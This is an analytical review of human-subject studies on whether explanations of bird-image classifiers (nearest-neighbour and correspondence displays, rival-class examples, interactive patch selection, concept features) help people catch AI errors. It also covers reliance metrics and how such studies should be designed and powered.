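An explanation that conflicts with a right label can lower accuracy by making people abandon the label, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that incorrect explanations made people accept more wrong labels. When the label is wrong, a conflicting explanation, such as three photos of the true species, could help people reject it. For over-reliance, the most important comparison is between the two rows with wrong labels.

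Morrison and colleagues use measures from earlier research that can separate these effects. One is the share of people who start with a wrong answer and switch to the AI's right one. Another is the share who start with a right answer and keep it when the AI is wrong. Both are based on fairly few answers. With 136 people and three birds per combination, each row has 408 final answers, or about 100 for each mix of expertise and explanation type if the groups were equal (own arithmetic). In addition, half the AI's labels in the study were wrong, although the model was right on 86% of the photos from the bird families used.

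### How good does an explanation have to be?

Morrison and colleagues classified explanations as correct or incorrect, but real explanations are often partly correct. Baer and colleagues tested four levels of correctness with 200 people. They avoided images because people can often see the answer for themselves, which hides the effect of a poor explanation.

In one study, participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The AI's choice depended on a peak or valley in each line, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked part of the line as important. In the fully correct version, it covered the section with the deciding peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area overlapped with that section. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice for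 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy (%) | Could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100% (perfect heatmaps), but did not fall meaningfully further at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, since the interval runs from about a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people scored 80% or more, and many others scored close to the level of guessing.

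Participants were much less aware of the problem than these scores might suggest. At the two lowest levels of heatmap correctness, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heatmaps. An explanation can therefore make people feel they understand an AI even when they can barely predict what it will do. This could plausibly lead to over-reliance, but the experiment didn't test that, because the simulated AI was always right and participants never had to decide whether to accept its answers.

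In Baer and colleagues' task, the AI also always used the right feature, so a faithful heatmap always pointed to it. When an AI makes a mistake, a faithful explanation may point to the wrong feature. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning from its plausibility to people and its usefulness to them. When CHM-Corr mislabels a gull, its boxes can faithfully show the patches it compared and look convincing without helping the user spot the mistake. Making the boxes more faithful wouldn't solve this. Baer and colleagues propose that future studies vary the AI's correctness separately from the explanation's, which would show whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals bad reasoning.

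### Explanations don't always increase over-reliance

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no clear increase in over-reliance when an AI explained its answers. They asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

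| Display | Used right advice (%) | Used wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8 | 35.5 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 |

The differences between displays were not statistically significant, but a moderate effect is still possible. If every answer is treated as independent, the plausible change in how often participants used wrong advice ranges from about −4 to +12 percentage points for verdict explanations and from −11 to +5 for uncertainty explanations (own arithmetic). Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could decline a wrong verdict without deciding it was wrong.

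The documents probably made a large difference. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. People followed links to outside sources far less often in earlier studies. Warren and colleagues suggest that placing the evidence on the same screen reduced the effort of checking, which fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Some participants also spotted errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

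Still, only 55% and 57% of people in the two explanation groups opened all the documents, compared with 83% of people without an explanation. Some people apparently used the explanation instead of the evidence. With only two short documents, this didn't clearly increase mistakes, but it might if the evidence were longer or harder to read.

Image classification differs from this task because users can see the photo without opening anything, but the photo alone may not be enough to judge the label. Most adults can read a document and see that it contradicts a claim about windmills. To see that a gull has been wrongly labeled "Western Gull", they need to know what a Western Gull looks like and which other gulls resemble it. People already have this kind of knowledge about everyday objects, which may be why users without an explanation did so well on ImageNet in 2022.

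For birds, the closest equivalent to Warren and colleagues' documents would be a field-guide entry that names the features separating the species from similar ones. With such an entry, the boxes could work like quotations from a source, showing the user which parts of the photo to check. The current boxes are more like quotations chosen only because they support the verdict. The uncertainty explanations also quoted evidence against the verdict, and a correspondence display could do the same by marking the parts that match worst. If the beak of a supposed Indigo Bunting matched none of the examples, a box around it would give a novice a reason to doubt the label. But a turned head or a shadow can also cause a poor match, so such boxes could easily lead people to reject more correct labels too.

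## Do examples from rival classes, or control over the AI's attention, work better?

Nearest-neighbour and correspondence displays show only examples of the species the AI named, so users never see the species the AI may have confused with it. One remedy is to add examples from rival species. Another is to let users choose which parts of the photo the classifier compares and see whether its label changes. In separate studies on CUB, users were about ten percentage points more accurate with rival examples than with examples of one species. Control over the classifier's attention made almost no difference to accuracy.

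### One photo from each of five species

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues call the display of examples from rival classes "probable-class nearest neighbours". For each of the AI's five most likely classes, the program finds the training photo closest to the input. The user still sees five examples, but each shows a different species.

In the paper's main example, the AI wrongly labels a tern "Caspian Tern". Five photos of Caspian Terns look much like the input, so a user who asks "Does this look like a Caspian Tern?" has good reason to say yes. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 correspondence study, users shown plain kNN examples wrongly accepted "Caspian Tern" for an Elegant Tern 13 times.

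With the PCNN display, only one photo shows a Caspian Tern, and the other four show the closest matches from other likely species. The user can now judge which of the five the bird most resembles. A strong resemblance to the Caspian Tern may be convincing by itself, but much less so if the bird looks even more like another tern.

This comparison works best when the true species is one of the five. A standard ResNet-50 bird classifier ranks the true species first for 85.86% of CUB test photos and among its top five for 97.48%. The five photos would therefore include the true species for about 82% of the classifier's mistakes and show only wrong species for the other 18% (own arithmetic).

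The display may also make users doubt a correct label, because they still see four similar species when the AI is right. And one photo per species can't show how much its members vary. If the only Caspian Tern photo shows the bird in flight and the input bird is standing, a standing bird of another species may look like a better match.

### How the same photos can correct the classifier

PCNN photos can also improve the AI's label before a user sees it. Nguyen and colleagues trained an image comparator, a neural network that takes two photos and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show the same species. They trained it on matching pairs and on pairs of similar-looking birds from different species. For each of the classifier's ten most likely species, the program then computes

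new score = classifier's confidence × comparator's score for the nearest photo

The species with the highest new score becomes the label. In one example, the classifier mistook a Lazuli Bunting for an Indigo Bunting, and the comparator corrected it. The products are this report's own calculations.

| Species | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo Bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
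| Blue Grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli Bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

In the 2024 version of the paper, this step raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CUB from 85.83% to 88.59%. Accuracy reached only 86.55% when the training pairs matched birds with randomly chosen other species instead of similar-looking ones. The whole process takes about 65 milliseconds per photo, compared with almost seven seconds for CHM-Corr's re-ranking.

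### The study with 60 users

Nguyen and colleagues tested the display on 60 lay volunteers from their own institution. One group saw five photos of the species the AI named, and the other saw one photo from each of the AI's top five species. Each volunteer judged the improved classifier's labels for 30 photos, drawn from 300 right and 300 wrong predictions. The main text gives the group sizes as 33 and 27, while the appendix gives 35 and 25. The number of recorded answers fits the main text's figures.

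The false rejection rates, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (lower means readier to reject) in this table are own arithmetic from the published results.

| | Five photos of one species | One photo each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 54.55 | 64.58 |
| Correct rejection rate (%) | 22.28 | 49.31 |
| False rejection rate (%) | 9.01 | 20.22 |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Criterion | 1.05 | 0.43 |

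The ten-point difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, as its approximate 95% interval runs from 5.6 to 14.5 points (own arithmetic). But about 53% of the labels were wrong in the single-species group, compared with about 50% in the PCNN group, which put the single-species users at a disadvantage because they rejected so few. If half the labels had been wrong in both groups, the same rejection rates would give accuracies of 56.6% and 64.5%, a difference of about eight points.

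The single-species users accepted about 78% of wrong labels. The paper presents this over-reliance as a known problem and states that users in the 2022 study accepted wrong bird labels 81.5% of the time. But 81.5% is the acceptance rate for all labels, correct and wrong. The kNN users accepted about 67% of wrong labels.

With the corrected figure, single-species examples look worse in the newer study than in the 2022 one. Users in the 2022 study had passed an entry test, which the newer study did not have, and had seen six reference photos before each trial. Either the test or the photos could have helped them.

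### Did rival examples make people more discerning?

Boxes made people reject more labels without improving d′, a measure of how well they told right labels from wrong ones. Rival examples also made people reject more labels, both right and wrong, but raised d′ from 0.58 to 0.82. Even with no bias toward accepting or rejecting labels, a user with a d′ of 0.58 would score only 61.4% on an equal mix of right and wrong labels, about three points less than the PCNN group. By the same calculation, about half of the eight-point gain came from people rejecting labels more readily, and the other half from telling right labels from wrong ones better.

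The evidence for better discernment is only suggestive. Treating every answer as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.51 for the rise in d′, and the true interval is probably wider. The overall acceptance rates in the appendix also don't quite fit the rates in the table, and using the appendix rates shrinks the rise from 0.24 to 0.19 (own arithmetic). Still, a gain in discernment is plausible, because the rival photos give users information about the label that more photos of the same species can't.

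Users shown rival examples also reject many more correct labels. The classifier mislabels 11.4% of ordinary CUB test photos, or 114 in every 1,000. If users rejected correct and incorrect labels at the same rates as in the study, those with rival examples would catch 56 of these errors but reject 179 correct labels, while those with single-species examples would catch 25 and reject 80. Accuracy would be 76.3% with rival examples and 83.1% with single-species examples, compared with 88.6% for someone who accepted every label (own arithmetic).

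A designer who considers missed errors and false rejections equally bad would therefore do better to show neither display. Rival examples become worthwhile when a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a false rejection. People may reject labels less readily when errors are rarer, which would change these figures.

The study can't show whether rival examples work better than boxes, since neither group saw boxes. CHM-Corr users had a higher d′ in 2022 (1.17), but so did users with no explanation (1.05), so the gap probably comes more from differences between the studies than from the displays. Combining the displays might also help, since boxes on rival examples could draw a user's eye to the beak that distinguishes two species, but neither study tested this.

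### Which examples should the display show?

Nguyen and colleagues say they were, as far as they know, the first to report that examples from several classes help people make decisions. Liu, Tian and colleagues had already used a similar display in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023). They showed people the nearest example from each of two classes, without the AI's label, and asked them to choose a class. The tasks were to tell butterflies from moths and to decide whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia.

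Liu and colleagues focused mainly on how the program measures similarity. When it uses features trained only for classification, it can pick a "nearest" example that people find quite different from the image being classified. The team therefore also trained a network on human judgements about which of two images looks more like a third. When this network chose the examples, lay people classified 79.1% of the X-rays correctly, which the paper gives as 15.3% higher than with ordinary classifier features.

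This matters for PCNN because it chooses its photos using ordinary classifier features. If the photo of the true species looked like a poor match to people, and the photo of the wrongly predicted species looked like a good one, the comparison would make the wrong label look better. Liu and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme form of this, pairing the closest example from the predicted class with the most distant example from the other class. They warn that such a display would encourage over-reliance and may be unethical in practice.

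Another approach keeps the examples in the predicted class but chooses typical members instead of those most similar to the image. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) does this for handwritten Kannada characters. When the AI misreads an oddly written character, ordinary nearest neighbours may be equally odd members of the wrong class. Typical members make the mismatch easier to see. For birds, this would mean showing textbook Western Gulls rather than the ones most like the California Gull in the photo. But an unusual bird that the AI labelled correctly would also look out of place among textbook examples.

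Telling people the AI's second choice may not be enough to help them catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which isn't specific to images, tested "Top-2 assistance" on 122 low-confidence items. On items the AI got right, people with this help were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people without it. On items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. A PCNN display gives people something to check each candidate against, which may be why it helped more with errors, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

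### Letting users choose the patches

CHM-Corr chooses the patches it compares automatically, and some of them show background or parts that many species share. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen and colleagues built CHM-Corr++, a version that lets the user select the patches on a 7 × 7 grid over the photo. The classifier repeats its comparison using only those patches, then shows a new label, new examples and new boxes. Users can do this as often as they like before accepting or rejecting the original label.

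In one example, the original patches covered only a bird's body, and the classifier labelled it a Summer Tanager. When the user selected patches on both the body and the beak, the label changed to Cardinal, which was correct. Ideally, the user learns that the original label depended on the classifier ignoring the beak.

The 18 machine-learning experts mentioned earlier made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20, 560 with the ordinary CHM-Corr display and 840 with the interactive one. Half of the photos in the test pool had wrong labels. I calculated the false rejection rates and d′ myself.

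| | Ordinary display | Interactive display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 72.68 | 73.57 |
| Correct rejection rate (%) | 60.13 | 59.39 |
| False rejection rate (%) | 14.79 | 13.21 |
| d′ | 1.30 | 1.35 |

People used the control about twice per photo, but it barely changed their answers. The difference in accuracy is 0.9 points, with an interval from about −4.7 to 6.5 (own arithmetic). The true interval is probably wider, because this calculation treats the 70 batches as coming from 70 people. The study rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one.

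### Does it help to see the label change?

Nguyen and colleagues also divided the interactive decisions by what happened to the label after the user chose new patches.

| Original label | After the user chose patches | Users' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80 |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21 |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11 |
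| Wrong | Became right | 65.43 |

Users rejected a wrong label 65.43% of the time when their patches led the classifier to the correct label, compared with 52.55% when the wrong label persisted. These outcomes depended on the photo and on what the user did, rather than on random assignment, so we can't conclude from the difference that seeing the correction helped users.

A label that won the original vote narrowly is easier to change, and users may have rejected it anyway because of its low confidence score. Someone who already doubts a label may keep trying new patches until it changes. A user who knows that the beak matters is more likely to find the right label and to reject the wrong one. Any of these could produce the 13-point difference even if the new label had no influence on the user.

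Across all wrong labels, users of the interactive display also rejected slightly fewer than users of the ordinary display, which is evidence against a simple benefit from interaction. If seeing the label change helped in some trials, seeing it stay the same must have hurt in others. The team suggests that people take a stable label as confirmation, which could explain the harm.

A change of label does seem to be a clue that the original label was wrong. The averages imply that the label changed in roughly a quarter of the trials where it was originally right and in between 53% and 72% of those where it was wrong. Someone who rejected a label whenever it changed, and accepted it otherwise, would score between about 64% and 73% on an equal mix of right and wrong labels. These are this report's own calculations, and they assume that the five rows cover all the interactive trials. Users already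 scored about 73% without the control, so they may have learned little from the label changes that they couldn't see for themselves.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement. One is that most CUB photos show a clear, well-centred bird, so the classifier already attends to roughly the right area. Control might matter more in cluttered scenes. The other is that the classifier often can't find the right label whichever patches the user selects. If none of the 50 shortlisted training photos shows the true species, no selection can help. In one example, the label for a Chipping Sparrow changed three times, each time from one wrong sparrow species to another.

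The participants were experts in machine learning, not birds, which may also have affected the results. Choosing useful patches requires knowing which body parts distinguish similar species, and novices lack that knowledge. An experienced birdwatcher might get more from the same tool.

### Correcting named features

Users may find it easier to correct an AI when they can see what it got wrong. Bogani and colleagues tested this with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first detects named features, such as "striped chest", and then uses them to predict the label. In their bird study, 342 people classified photos of two sparrow species. Some participants could switch any of six features on or off and see how the label changed.

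The table shows each group's accuracy. The figures marked "about" are this report's own calculations from rounded averages and could be off by up to 4.5 points.

| Support | All photos (%) | AI right (%) | AI wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label only | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Label and detected features | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Label and features that users can change | 83 | 89 | 60 |

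The groups that saw features were significantly more accurate than people with no AI support, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's label. When the AI was wrong, people who could change the features scored about ten points higher than people who could only read them. However, each person saw only two photos that the AI got wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with no AI support still seem to have done best on those photos, so being able to change the features did not fully protect people from the AI's mistakes.

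About a third of the people who could change features never did so. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label. But this comparison removes the less engaged people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference in their other study, on fraudulent emails. That argument is only partly convincing, since effort may have mattered more for unfamiliar birds than for emails.

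People used the control sensibly, changing 33% of the features the AI had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly. The feature controls look more promising, perhaps because a novice can see whether a sparrow's chest is striped, whereas no choice of patches in CHM-Corr++ is clearly right or wrong. But the sparrow task was also much simpler, with two species instead of 200 and features that the researchers had selected and checked by hand.

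### Editing the photo

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different label. For a bird, it might show that the predicted species would change if the wing were red instead of blue. Like a rival example, it draws attention to the difference between two classes.

In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues let 24 people edit bird photos in this way, using mock-ups instead of a working classifier. Six menus each offered two versions of a body part, which made 64 possible birds. After each edit, participants could see whether the label and its explanation changed.

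Half of the participants found this overwhelming, and in 61 of 72 trials people changed one part at a time to keep track of the effects. But six participants used the edits to correct their misreading of an explanation. Participants had to identify the most and least important body parts, not accept or reject labels, so the study doesn't show whether editing helps people catch the AI's errors.

Developers can't easily use automatic scores to choose the best counterfactual display. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard scores with people's ratings on three datasets and found that the correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets.

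Counterfactuals may be more useful for teaching people before they judge any labels. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) taught people to distinguish bird species using explanations that swapped a region of one bird for a region of another. People learned better when the swap matched body parts, such as a head for a head. However, the study deliberately used photos on which its method produced more matching swaps than rival methods did, so the method's usual advantage is probably smaller.

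## How should such studies be designed, and when can their results be compared?

In the 2022 correspondence study, users who saw plain kNN examples of the species the AI named judged 64.75% of bird labels correctly. In the *PCNN* study, users who saw five photos of the named species judged only 54.55% correctly. This gap of 10.2 percentage points is as large as the improvement from rival examples in the *PCNN* study, so a change of protocol can apparently affect accuracy as much as a change of display.

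### Two studies of nearly the same display

The table compares the two groups, using the protocols that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022 and Nguyen and colleagues published for *PCNN*.

| | 2022 study, kNN examples | *PCNN* study, examples of one species |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on CUB (%) | 85.46 | 88.59 |
| Wrong labels in the test | About 50% | 53% |
| Reference photos before each trial | Six | None mentioned |
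| Entry test | Five trials, no mistakes allowed | None |
| Participants | 59 paid Prolific users | 33 volunteers from the authors' institution |
| Confidence score | Shown | Text says hidden, sample screens show it |

The mix of labels explains about two points of the gap, which leaves about eight.

Reluctance to say "no" can't account for the rest, because the volunteers rejected fewer wrong labels than the 2022 users (22% against 33%) but more correct ones (9% against 4%). They were worse at telling wrong labels from correct ones, with a d′ of 0.58 against 1.35.

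There is no sign that the missing entry test let in a careless minority who rejected many right labels by clicking at random. Such a minority would have made accuracy on right labels differ widely between volunteers, but the standard deviation was only 7.7 points. Each volunteer judged about 14 right labels, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 points even if everyone had the same tendency to reject them (own arithmetic). The volunteers may still all have tried a little less hard than paid users.

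The errors were probably harder to spot, because the *PCNN* comparator had already corrected some of those whose nearest example looked unlike the input. The remaining errors tend to come with convincing examples. This could explain why the volunteers missed more errors, but not why they rejected more correct labels.

The lack of reference photos could explain both. Someone who has just seen six more photos of a species has a better idea of how much its members vary, which should help with unusual birds of that species and with lookalikes. This is the most plausible single cause, but nobody has tested it, and several things changed at once.

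Whether two studies can be compared therefore depends on which figure is being compared.

| Figure | What it corrects for | What can still distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Nothing | Share of wrong labels, readiness to reject, difficulty, users, other information on screen |
| Correct and false rejection rates | Share of wrong labels, if people behave the same way at every error rate | Readiness to reject, difficulty, users, other information on screen |
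| d′ | Share of wrong labels and readiness to reject | Difficulty, users, other information on screen |
| Difference from a baseline group in the same study | Most of what the two groups share | Whether the baseline is the same in both studies, and whether the effect depends on the setting |

Even the last row should be interpreted carefully. Rival examples added about eight points on an equal mix of labels in the *PCNN* study, but they might add less for people who had already seen six reference photos.

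### Changing only the display

The safest comparison within a study changes only the thing being tested and keeps the classifier, photos, labels and confidence scores the same, as the 2022 comparison of CHM-Corr with CHM-NN did.

Comparing two displays sometimes requires two classifiers, since kNN and CHM-Corr each use different examples. Researchers can then limit the test to photos that both classifiers label identically, such as the phoebe that both labeled an Olive-sided Flycatcher. They would also have to hide the confidence scores or show both groups the same score. The result would apply only to errors that the classifiers share, which are probably harder than average.

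Studies need a group that sees the AI's label without an explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) included one and found no evidence that explanations based on features, examples or both improved any form of reliance. If the study had compared the explanation styles only with each other, similar scores could have meant that they all helped or that none did.

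To support a claim of complementarity, a study also needs a group that sees no AI output. One way to test this group is to use only two species, as Bogani and colleagues did. Another is to ask "Is this a Western Gull?" without saying that an AI proposed the name. This question measures how well people can check a name by themselves, but not how well they could have come up with it.

### Counting both kinds of rejection

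Researchers should report correct and false rejections separately and test directly whether a display affects the two differently. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase. The change in the share of wrong advice they overrode, from 40.0% to 37.7%, was not statistically significant.

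The explanations' effect on whether people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (*p* = 0.387). Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that people became better at telling good advice from bad, even though their overall measure of appropriate reliance improved.

Researchers also need to choose the share of wrong labels deliberately. At CHM-Corr's ordinary error rate of 16.7%, a user has to judge about 90 photos to see 15 wrong labels, compared with 30 photos when half the labels are wrong. Making half the labels wrong and reweighting the results requires fewer judgments, and researchers can test a smaller group at the ordinary rate to check whether people behave the same way when errors are rare. The weights should reflect confidence as well as correctness, because nearly all the low-confidence labels were wrong when the 2022 estimates of team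 accuracy used samples with half the labels wrong.

Researchers should screen participants before showing them the display being tested, unlike in the 2022 study. They could ask everyone to match a few pairs of clearly different birds, with no AI involved, and then randomly assign those who pass to a display. If people drop out after that, researchers should report how many left each group.

### Should users answer before they see the AI?

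The 2022 study used a one-step design, in which users see the photo, the AI's label and the explanation together and decide once. In a two-step design, users first answer by themselves, then see the AI's output and may change their answer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty used a two-step design and four used a one-step design (some used both). Common interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative one in five and no clear effect in six. According to the review, researchers need to agree on their measures before they can compare such results. Participants in the reviewed studies were mostly novices, so two-step studies provide little evidence so far about experts.

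Asking users to classify an image before they see the AI's answer shows whether the AI changed their minds. If someone accepts the AI's label "Western Gull" for a California Gull, a one-step study can't show whether the AI misled them or they would have said "Western Gull" anyway.

But asking people for their own answer first may change how they use the AI's advice, since they have already looked carefully at the photo and committed to an answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment that compared the two designs. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and saw the AI's recommendation either from the start or only after making their own prediction. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the best attainable score differed between the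 designs, so people may have used the available information better in one than in the other, even though their accuracy was similar.

A one-step test is closer to ordinary use of a bird app that displays its label immediately, but a two-step test is better for finding out why people accept wrong labels.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but notes that the literature doesn't define the term well. Correct and false rejection rates fit this definition and require only one answer per photo.

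Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that agreement isn't always reliance. A person who already had the right answer and then saw the AI confirm it may not have relied on the AI at all. They therefore count only the cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's, and they use the same two measures as Morrison and colleagues did with bird photos:

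AI reliance = (times the user switches to the AI's right answer) / (times the user starts wrong and the AI is right)

self-reliance = (times the user keeps a right answer) / (times the user starts right and the AI is wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. The invented example below has 200 photos, two possible species for each, and an AI that is right half the time.

| User's first answer | AI's label | Photos | User's final answer |
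|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Right on all 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches to the AI's label on 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Keeps the right answer on 26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Wrong on all 60 |

AI reliance is 18/30 = 60%, and self-reliance is 26/40 = 65%. The user rejects only 26 of the 100 wrong labels, so the correct rejection rate is much lower, at 26%. Of the 74 wrong labels the user accepts, the AI changed the user's mind on 14, and the user had already made the same mistake on the other 60.

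This is useful to know, but these measures can leave out one way that correspondences help. Suppose boxes led the user to notice the beak and change the answer on 15 of those 60 photos. The correct rejection rate would rise from 26% to 41%, while self-reliance would stay at 65%. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases because they regard a right answer that neither side started with as collaboration, not reliance. For a novice looking at similar gulls, a good display may help most in these cases.

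The two measures reveal trade-offs. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with an AI's help. Explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at switching to the AI's correct ones. Boxes had a similar effect in a 2022 study of bird labeling.

### Comparing users with the best attainable score

Guo and colleagues point out a contradiction in how over-reliance is usually discussed. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too rarely. Yet in several of these studies, most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too often. Both can be true if people choose the wrong cases in which to follow the AI.

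Their framework separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they need the user's first answer. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. The framework then compares four scores:

- The **baseline**, *R*₀, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's first answer.
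- The **benchmark**, *R*, is the best expected score for someone who chooses between the two answers and makes perfect use of the information available.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark**, *R*ₘ, is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real users did but picks the best cases in which to do so.
- The **observed score**, *B*, is what the real users achieved.

The distance between baseline and benchmark, *R* − *R*₀, is the most that combining the two could add. Guo and colleagues use it to scale two kinds of loss:

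reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

In the invented example, the user starts with 110 right answers and the AI has 100, so the baseline is 110. Both are right in 70 cases, only the AI is right in 30, and only the user is right in 40. Someone who always picked the right side of a disagreement would score 70 + 30 + 40 = 140. The user follows the AI in 32 of the 70 disagreements, rightly in 18 and wrongly in 14, and so scores 70 + 18 + (40 − 14) = 114. The best possible score for someone who follows the AI 32 times is 138, reached by following it in all 30 disagreements where it is right and in two where it is wrong.

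Reliance loss is therefore (140 − 138)/30, or about 7%, while discrimination loss is (138 − 114)/30 = 80%. This user follows the AI about as often as they should, but on the wrong photos, so advising them to trust it a little more or less would hardly help.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the law-school questions from the study by Bansal and colleagues. People did better than the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from failing to see which answers to accept. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell where an AI is likely to succeed, rather than adjust their general trust in it.

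Researchers can also use the framework to spot a poor experiment before running it. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even someone who chose perfectly between its answers and people's first answers would have done little better than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to testing complementarity. A pilot with a few dozen people would be enough to spot this problem.

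For bird photos, the benchmark is very demanding because its ideal user sees the photo and knows how photos relate to species, as an excellent ornithologist would. For that user, an explanation adds no information, because it only presents the photo and the AI's output in another form. A novice doesn't know how photos relate to species, and examples of a species can supply some of that knowledge. A large discrimination loss therefore doesn't show that a better display could recover all of it.

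Discrimination loss can also differ between groups with the same d′. The 2022 study has no first answers, but a similar loss can be calculated by comparing real users with an ideal user who rejects the same share of labels, all of them wrong. For CHM-NN users, who rejected 23% of labels, the ideal score is 73.1%, or 7.3 points above their actual score. For CHM-Corr users, who rejected 34%, it is 83.7%, or 14.0 points above (own arithmetic). By this measure, the boxes nearly doubled the loss, although d′ was the same in both groups. A study of boxes should therefore report d′ as well, so that readers don't mistake a greater readiness to reject labels for a worse ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

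### Users are a sample, and so are the photos

The rank test in the 2022 study treats the users as a random sample, but the 600 photos that each group judged, with about three users per photo, are a sample too. If one group happens to get easier photos, the resulting difference between groups can look like an effect of the display.

Three people who judge the same confusing gull will tend to make the same mistake, so their answers provide less information than answers about three different gulls. A test on users' scores treats their answers as if they came from separate photos. If the true difficulty of photos varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, allowing for the repeated photos would widen the interval for CHM-Corr's lead over ResNet-50 on birds from 1.2–7.2 points to about 0.4–8.0 (own arithmetic). The lead would be much less certain with 60 photos instead of 600.

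The comparison between people who saw the boxes and people who didn't is safer, because both groups judged the same photos, so the photos' difficulty can't explain a difference between them. The result could still change with new photos, since boxes may help with some and hurt with others.

A model with crossed random effects handles both sources of variation. "Crossed" means that each user judges many photos and many users judge each photo. A simple version for comparing boxes with hidden boxes is

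*z*(chance of rejecting) = β₀ + β₁*W* + β₂*S* + β₃*WS* + user effect + photo effect

Here, *W* is ½ for a wrong label and −½ for a right one, and *S* is 1 when the user sees boxes and 0 otherwise. The user effect captures how readily each person rejects labels, and the photo effect captures how suspicious each photo looks to users in general.

With this coding, β₁ is d′ without boxes, and β₃ is the change in d′ when the boxes appear. β₂ is the change in readiness to reject when the boxes appear, and a positive value means a lower criterion. One model therefore estimates both effects of the boxes. It should let users differ in discernment and let the effect of the boxes vary between photos, or the interval for β₃ will be too narrow.

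### How many users are enough?

CHM-Corr users beat CHM-NN users on birds by 4.0 points. The standard deviations in the two groups were 9.08 and 8.14, which combine to 8.62, so the effect is 4.0/8.62, or about 0.46 standard deviations. To detect an effect of size *d* with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, a simple comparison needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d²*

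users per group. For *d* = 0.46, this gives 74. With about 60 users per group, the 2022 study had roughly a 70% chance of detecting an effect of this size (own arithmetic).

Planning a new study around 74 users would be optimistic, because a significant first result often overstates the true effect. If boxes add two points instead of four, each group needs about 300 users.

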